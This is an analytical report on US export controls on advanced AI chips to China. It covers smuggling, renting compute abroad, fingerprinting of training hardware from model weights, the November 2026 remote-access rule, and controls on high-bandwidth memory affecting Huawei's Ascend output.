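The United States therefore depends on the countries the chips pass through. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. Taiwan has charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of those servers allegedly reached China. Under the rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, sellers also need a licence to send high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries, unless the buyer is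 a US-based company or its subsidiary. BIS can now examine many buyers in these countries before the chips leave, when it has the most leverage.

### Checking where a chip is

CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. For example, a trusted server could send the chip a request and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and an owner cannot speed them up, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request comes from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply would only make the chip appear farther away.

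BIS could use the method to find out which chips had disappeared and who had bought them. The method would also replace the guess about detection rates with data, at least for new chips. It would not cover chips already in China that lack the software. A chip that stops replying might be broken, switched off or smuggled. Knowing where a chip is would not show who is using it over a network.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was meant to require location checks for exported AI chips. CNAS argues that BIS could start requiring them without a new law by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences. The November 2026 rules give BIS more opportunities to do so because they require licences for more exports to Southeast Asia.

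A cheaper proposal is to pay informants a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for this in April 2025. Large smuggling schemes need many people to cooperate, and any of them could report the others.

### What the prices show

Smuggling weakens the controls, but the prices Chinese buyers pay are evidence that the controls have made chips scarce. In one 2024 case, a broker arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. Epoch AI puts the manufacturer's price in other cases at about $25,000. It estimates that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the original, though the premium in another large case was only 28%.

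Part of the premium pays smugglers for the risk of prison, but buyers would be unlikely to pay it if Huawei's chips or the legal H20 worked as well for them. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall after Washington lifted the block, so some buyers had evidently been using smuggled chips as a substitute for ones they could no longer buy legally.

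CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe general shortage at the time. Small cloud companies may have bought more chips than they could rent out while leading developers were still short of large, modern clusters. A high purchase price therefore shows that some buyers badly wanted certain chips, but it doesn't show that every Chinese company lacked compute.

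Smugglers have replaced only part of what the controls kept out. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.1 million, out of a world stock of around 20 million. China once accounted for as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and without the controls, even a tenth of the world's stock would have given it two million.

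ChinaTalk's count of the compute available to China, including rented chips, would be about 2.35 million H100e without smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises it by 28%. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, that increase is worth roughly one month of progress for China's models. The top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, would be worth about two and a half months.

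Those figures assume that the chips are spread among Chinese developers in proportion to their other compute. A lab that received a larger share would gain more. But many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, far fewer than a large training run needs. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, and that nobody knows how well other engineers could. Some buyers would also have rented chips abroad or bought Huawei's if they could not get smuggled ones, so China's net gain in compute is smaller than the total compute of the smuggled chips.

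## Chips rented in other countries

Smuggling a restricted chip into China breaks US law, but for years a Chinese company could use the same chip abroad at little legal risk. It could rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, send its code and data over the internet, and download the finished model. This practice, known as remote access, may now give China more computing power than smuggling does.

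### Why a rule on shipping chips left out renting

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands. When a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the data-centre operator keeps it. For this reason, BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale.

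The October 2023 limits came close to covering such rentals by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, BIS did not say whether a Malaysian operator that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. The industry assumed it was not. BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law, because it urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would give BIS power over the use of controlled chips through the internet. The House of Representatives passed it, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November 2026.

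Chinese companies used the gap on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

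Malaysia gained from Singapore's shortage of electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, while Malaysia offered tax breaks, quick permits and industrial electricity at half Singapore's price or less, according to ServerNews, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. According to the same report, Aivres, a company closely tied to the Chinese server maker Inspur, helps to buy Nvidia hardware through a US-registered business and exports it to Aolani, a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Aolani rents the computing power to ByteDance.

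The Wall Street Journal put the cost of 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia, all intended for ByteDance, at over $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. If the chips are B200s, they have at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

### The cap that BIS never enforced

The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips in countries such as Malaysia with its January 2025 AI Diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could get chips freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained closed. Every other country had a quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells, which are each more powerful than an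 H100, would alone have exceeded Malaysia's quota.

Buyers could avoid the quotas in two main ways. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large American cloud companies could also get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

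Quotas would have limited renting indirectly, by capping the number of chips available to rent. They would also have limited everyone else in those countries, including customers with no connection to China. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres that used more than 10 megawatts, but for 18 months it put no new limit on renting.

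The withdrawal also left exporters unsure about the remaining rules (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence to buy chips. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had. Chinese companies could therefore keep the computing power they had gained and still rent more.

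### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). About three quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

The institute also estimated China's total supply for 2026 at 4.6 million H100e. If the 24% applies to that total, Chinese companies rent about 1.1 million H100e abroad, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

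The institute says rented compute is hard to measure. Cloud companies rarely name their customers or say how much each one uses, and Chinese companies disclose very little. The French investment bank Natixis had the same difficulty with data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Based on known owners and tenants, it linked 32% of their working capacity to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover all kinds of data centre, including those that run online shops and social media.

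### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Estimates of national totals do not show which developers used the best American chips. In November 2026, Will DePue of the non-profit Unemployment Labs published a way to find out from the models themselves. It works only on models with publicly released weights.

Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random numbers. A generator produces these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so they are not truly random. PyTorch, the software most developers use, splits this work among many threads that run at the same time. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has, and it determines where each random number ends up.

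Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example. If 48 threads share the work, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 threads share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Real chips have far more threads. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. At 2,048 threads per unit, an H100 divides the work among 270,336 threads and a B300 among 303,104.

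Training changes most of the starting numbers beyond recognition, but some remain unchanged. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and training may not alter the rows for tokens that never appear in its training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the unchanged numbers. He calculated that, with so many attempts, the best accidental match would be about eight standard deviations above the level expected from chance. The best matches for the six models he identified were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above that level.

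| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | B300 reproduced 445 of 469 rows exactly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
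| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

The test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most convincing. Of the 24 rows the B300 did not reproduce exactly, 16 were still very similar and training had partly changed the other eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue ran the same test on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on H800s. An H100, which has the same layout as the H800, reproduced all 57,344 surviving values. The B300 could not reproduce V3's values, and the H100 could not reproduce V4-Flash's. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so the difference came from the chip.

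DePue also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. Separate research supports the idea that starting numbers leave lasting traces. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's random initialisation can serve as a fingerprint, though they used it to identify models, not chips.

### What the fingerprints leave open

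The fingerprint identifies the type of chip that produced the model's starting numbers, which takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for training. A developer could in principle initialise a model on one Blackwell chip and train it on thousands of chips of another type. DePue's 24 checks make this less likely. Developers usually disclose the chips they trained on, so the agreement between the fingerprints and those disclosures suggests that they normally initialise and train on the same type of chip. But a company with something to hide might behave differently from those that disclosed their hardware.

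For five of the six models, a specially configured AMD chip could also explain the result. The MI300X has 304 processing units, and DePue found that it reproduced the Blackwell pattern when only 148 or 152 of them were active. He used finer numerical details to rule out the AMD chip for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five. The AMD explanation would not help the companies much, because the MI300X is also subject to US export controls.

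The fingerprints also cannot show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law, as DePue acknowledges. In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells that were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If so, someone probably smuggled them. But DeepSeek could have left the same fingerprints by renting chips in Malaysia. Renting abroad is the more likely explanation for Moonshot, which rents its computing power for training and prefers foreign suppliers.

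DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he has not named, checked his results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the published code did not yet cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro.

His estimates of chip numbers are much weaker evidence than the fingerprints, because they depend on guesses about how long training took and how much data it used. He put Kimi K3's training at 4,500 Blackwells and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at 3,000, each running for two to three months, and the five largest runs together at about 12,000. As a rough guide, 12,000 B200s would be less than 3% of the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies may rent. A few rented clusters could therefore be enough for the final training runs of several leading Chinese laboratories,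 though not for all their experiments or for serving users.

Given the study, DeepSeek's V4 is poor evidence that a laboratory can stay close to the frontier without the best hardware. DeepSeek developed V3's efficient methods on chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China, but it probably trained V4 on chips that BIS had never allowed Nvidia to sell there.

This explanation fits other Chinese laboratories less well. The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had the fingerprint of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own specialised AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six or seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, so Blackwell chips do not seem to have been essential in 2026. A Hopper fingerprint does not show that a company followed the rules, because the restricted H100 has the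 same fingerprint as the H800, which Nvidia once sold legally in China.

### The rule of November 2026

Four days after DePue revised his report, BIS released a rule on remote access. It took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said in *News and Updates* (2026) that the rule would prevent companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions.

BIS still has no general power over computing services, so the rule controls the chips instead. As National Law Review explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP in total, now or in the future, to restricted companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit applies anywhere outside the United States. If an operator starts using chips already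 installed abroad to supply Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs permission.

A data centre passes the limit of 12 million TPP with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, by National Law Review's calculation. According to Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, Clifford Kurz of the ratings agency S&P said this corresponds to about one megawatt of power, so most data centres are large enough for the rule to matter. If DePue's estimates are right, the Blackwell cluster used for Kimi K3 was about 13 times the limit, and the one used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about nine times.

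A company could still do useful work below the limit. The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 would take 757 H100s about five months. That would have produced a very good model in 2024, but it is too slow and too small for a flagship model in 2027. A developer might also try to rent just under the limit from each of several operators. BIS partly anticipated this by counting data centres together if they share resources or workloads, even if only a network connects them. Separate operators could still supply chips for experiments or for running finished models, which do not need thousands of chips constantly exchanging data.

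A chip exporter must also obtain the data centre's checks on who its tenants are and who owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a tenant that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever rents them. BIS cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. To be exempt, US-based companies must report to BIS every month. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion rule and its quotas.

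The new policy targets Chinese use more directly than the quotas did, but it leaves important gaps. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so it could approve large rentals. The limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shopping sites and social media show, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance could presumably use rented chips to run TikTok's recommendations, and BIS would have to detect any use of them to train a language model instead.

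The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says that its 2023 wording already covered renting if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. By that reading, some rentals that the industry thought were legal were not. WilmerHale points out that this position conflicts with BIS's older advice on cloud computing, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority. An operator could use both points to challenge the rule in court.

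### The first effects

Suppliers reacted quickly. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is now searching harder for computing power in Europe, where the 12 million TPP limit also applies.

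The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, is harder to attribute. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that American companies' defences against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

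Lin reports that BIS has given some operators that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Until then, the rule mainly stops Chinese developers from adding capacity, so the loss of existing rentals probably does not explain a delay in November. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027 if the company lost all its foreign compute, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference.

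Spare capacity in Southeast Asia is also mostly a forecast so far. Kurz expects some operators to need new customers because Chinese companies rent many of the region's large data centres. Natixis cites a calculation that the owner of a B200 cluster bought mainly with debt must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, so an owner that lost a Chinese tenant could quickly start losing money. But demand from other customers remains strong. *‘Chilling effect’*, in The Business Times, reports that the American operator Digital Realty has so many applicants for a new 50-megawatt site in Singapore that it has to choose among them. If American companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave, the rule will increase American compute as well as reduce China's.

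### The nearest thing to an experiment

Earlier controls took effect while Chinese companies were stockpiling chips, and researchers had few good measures of those companies' models. The November rule is a better test because it could suddenly remove a large source of compute from some developers and much less from others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

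The effect on China as a whole should be small. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, losing 24% of its compute would set China back by less than six weeks, which is within the error of any measure of the capability lag. The effect on one company could be much larger, since a developer that lost three quarters of its compute would fall about six and a half months further behind. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would normally be due in January 2027, and a delay of that length would push it to around the middle of the year.

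Comparing companies is therefore the most informative test. If chips are the main constraint, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek after February. If they all slow down equally, the defences against distillation are a more likely cause. Zhipu complicates the comparison because its next model may depend more on foreign compute than its earlier ones did. The comparison will show little if BIS grants most of the licences, so its decisions in the months after 17 February matter as much as the release dates.

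Rental prices would help show whether the rule is working. If it stops Chinese customers from renting chips abroad, the rent for an Nvidia chip should rise in China and fall in Malaysia, unless other customers quickly rent the freed chips. If neither price moves, Chinese companies are probably still renting chips abroad through licences or intermediaries.

Researchers can also look for Blackwell fingerprints in new Chinese models. Finding them in a model that a company began training after February would show that the company still had access to the chips, though not whether it had a licence. Their absence would prove little, because developers now know about the method and could overwrite the unused rows before publishing the weights, or keep the weights private.

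It is still unclear whether developers that lose foreign chips can train large models on Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If Moonshot lost its foreign compute and still released a competitive Kimi K4 on time, that would be strong evidence against the claim that access to American chips limits what Chinese developers can build.

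## The move to controls on memory and packaging, and Huawei's output

A Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia chips can turn to Huawei's Ascend chips if Huawei can make enough. Limits on the sale of finished chips cannot prevent this, because Huawei designs its own. In December 2024, BIS therefore began to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a part Huawei had been buying abroad.

### Why BIS turned to parts

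The 2022 and 2023 rules covered finished AI chips and many tools for making them, but not HBM. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out that Chinese companies could still buy huge quantities of it, mostly from Samsung, and combine it with their own processors. Huawei's Ascend 910B, for example, used Samsung memory.

HBM was an attractive target because every advanced AI chip needs it and almost all of it came from three companies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. BIS's own reason was that a fast processor needs equally fast memory. A country that could make good processors but not good memory would still have poor AI chips.

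### The memory rule of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with its limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule requires a licence to export a memory stack to China if its memory bandwidth density, which is its speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. BIS limited density rather than speed because chip designers could have got around a speed limit by using more stacks that were smaller and slower.

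By default, BIS refuses applications to supply Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. The foreign direct product rule extends the limits to Samsung and SK Hynix.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* makes an exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. The seller must come from the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip and ship directly to the plant that will package it. The finished chip must generally stay below the limits on processing power. If the packaging plant belongs to a Chinese company, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must stop supplying that customer and plant until it can explain the difference.

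In the text of the rule, 3.3 is only the upper limit of the exception, though CSIS describes it as the point at which the nationwide ban begins. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let China keep buying HBM2, which was introduced in 2016, under strict checks, and to block HBM2E and everything newer.

The rule exempts memory already packaged with a processor, which created an opening for smugglers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, for SemiAnalysis) alleges that two companies supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. BIS limits the exemption to packages whose main function is processing, but a customs officer cannot tell by looking whether a processor works.

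BIS also restricted tools for making HBM and for advanced packaging. The dies in an HBM stack exchange data through vertical connections called through-silicon vias, which start as narrow holes in the silicon. The rule covers machines that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, quickly and evenly enough for mass production. It also covers machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the vias.

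On the same day, BIS put 140 companies on the Entity List, including XMC, a small Chinese developer of HBM. It left out CXMT, China's leading memory maker. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* noted that CXMT was a major customer of Western toolmakers and suggested that BIS was relying on the new tool controls to hold the company back.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

Huawei also needs processor dies, and it had obtained many from TSMC through an intermediary despite being on the Entity List. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, cannot easily prevent this. A chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file, and the customer's contract may forbid the foundry from examining the file. If another company packages the chip, the foundry never sees the finished product.

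The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025, shifted the burden of proof. A foundry had to presume that any processor die it made with a 16-nanometre or finer process was a restricted data-centre chip. It could overcome this presumption in three ways:

- The designer was on a BIS list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, or came from Taiwan or a friendly country and agreed to extra reporting.
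- The foundry packaged the die itself, outside China, and confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packaged the die and confirmed the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit of 30 billion was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The count depends on packaging because a buyer can order dies that are each below the limit and have them combined later. BIS estimates a die's transistors by multiplying its area by the density of the manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die has 20 billion, well below the limit. Four of these dies in one package have 80 billion, but only the company that packages them knows they belong together.

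The January rule also corrected BIS's definition of an advanced memory factory, which had missed some producers of HBM. It widened the size limits and added any factory whose dies have more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. Sending American tools or staff to such a factory required a licence, even if its owner, like CXMT, was not on the Entity List.

The foundry rule may not have cut Huawei off from TSMC completely. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting TSMC-made server processors and network switches through shell companies. These are not AI chips, but making them in Taiwan leaves SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, more capacity for Ascend dies.

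### What happened in October 2025

The measures that governments announced around October 2025 covered subjects other than memory and packaging. Some accounts nevertheless date the move to memory and packaging controls to that month, nine months after the foundry rule.

BIS issued its rule on the subsidiaries of Entity List companies on 29 September (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). The White House suspended it for a year from 10 November, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*.

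The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published on 7 October 2025, that Chinese chipmakers had legally bought $38 billion worth of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee called for broader bans on tool sales by the United States and its allies, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, but its recommendation has no legal force.

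*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued on 9 October, extended China's controls on rare earths to some goods made abroad. According to Mayer Brown (2025), officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. Flash storage chips can have that many layers, while HBM stacks have about a dozen. Beijing suspended the notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025).

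### Why memory is a tighter bottleneck than packaging

To make HBM, a company must produce good memory dies, etch thousands of holes through each one, fill them with metal, grind the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stack the dies in exact alignment. A single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 99% chance of being good, 92% of the stacks will work, but at 95% per layer, only 66% will. A newcomer that is slightly worse at each step therefore throws away much more of what it makes.

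Packaging is difficult too, but China has more experience with it. Foreign chip companies have sent work to Chinese packaging firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Chinese companies can also still buy most of the tools. Epoch AI lists those needed for hybrid bonding, an advanced method that joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder:

| Step | Main suppliers | Do US controls apply? |
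|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | To Lam Research, but not to Tokyo Electron |
| Lining and filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Bonding wafers or dies | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Chinese companies seem to be buying these tools while they can. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

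The first row also describes a weakness in the memory controls, because HBM needs vias. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT can still get leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers.

### What the delay cost

Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling HBM since early 2024 in anticipation of the memory rule. On the day the rule was announced, Rhodium Group predicted "a furious rush" during the month before companies had to comply.

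Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Samsung had plenty to spare because it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip designers. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

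The month's delay considerably weakened the controls. According to Epoch AI's figures, a 910C has roughly 0.8 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the 7 million stacks from the final month could supply 875,000 chips with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Smugglers are thought to have brought about as much computing power into China in finished Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 combined. If a fifth of the packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, the figure falls to about 550,000 H100s. BIS had refused a six-month delay in 2022 for fear of stockpiling, but in 2024 Samsung shipped more than half of China's stockpile in one month.

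Enforcement failed to stop Huawei from receiving more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, according to Patel and colleagues. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B contains one large processor die and a 910C two, so the chips from both years needed about two million dies, not counting losses, which is fewer than TSMC had supplied. SMIC made some of the dies that Huawei used, but these two years of production are weak evidence of what Chinese factories could have done alone.

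### Where Huawei gets its memory in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table below converts each group to H100e, using Epoch AI's total and its estimate that the Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
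| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | The stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

For the stockpile, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used the stockpile's type of memory in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Allowing for failed packages, that took 7.6 million stacks. With the same allowance, the remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds another 150,000, because it assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

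The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It took the published revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, counted everything above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, though a distributor's revenue can jump for legitimate reasons. Patel and colleagues, who had reported the alleged scheme, thought in September 2025 that it had stopped. Without any smuggled HBM in either year, Huawei would make about 230,000 fewer chips in 2026, and its output would fall to roughly 720,000 H100e.

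The smuggled memory hardly changes how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and each does six to seven times as much arithmetic, so its total output is about 26 times as large. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's with the smuggled memory and 3.1% without it. Even at the extremes of the model's uncertainty, the figure reaches only 6%.

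For Chinese developers, though, 880,000 H100e is a lot, nearly a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated they could use in April 2026, including rented and smuggled chips. It will be hard to repeat, because about 43% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 chips depends on foreign HBM, and in the model, the stockpile runs out before the end of the year.

### Designing chips around the shortage

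Another 43% comes from the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed to avoid HBM altogether. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's. Epoch AI concludes that the memory is close to the low-power type used in phones, based on its speed and on what appears to be a photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of answering a request, in which a model reads the user's text. Slow memory matters less there, because the chip can process many words at once. The 950DT, which uses HBM, suits the second stage, in which the model writes its answer. By splitting the work, Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the stage that needs it most. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026, while CXMT was still making very little HBM, and planned the 950DT for the end of the year.

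This response is clever, but the two kinds of memory still aren't interchangeable. The 950PR is poorly suited to reinforcement learning and to writing answers for users. A total in H100e leaves out memory speed, so it hides much of the effect of the memory controls.

Huawei also made its processor dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now relies on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. The smaller dies probably explain the drop in processing scores that McGuire noticed in Huawei's plans.

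### From a memory gap to a processor gap

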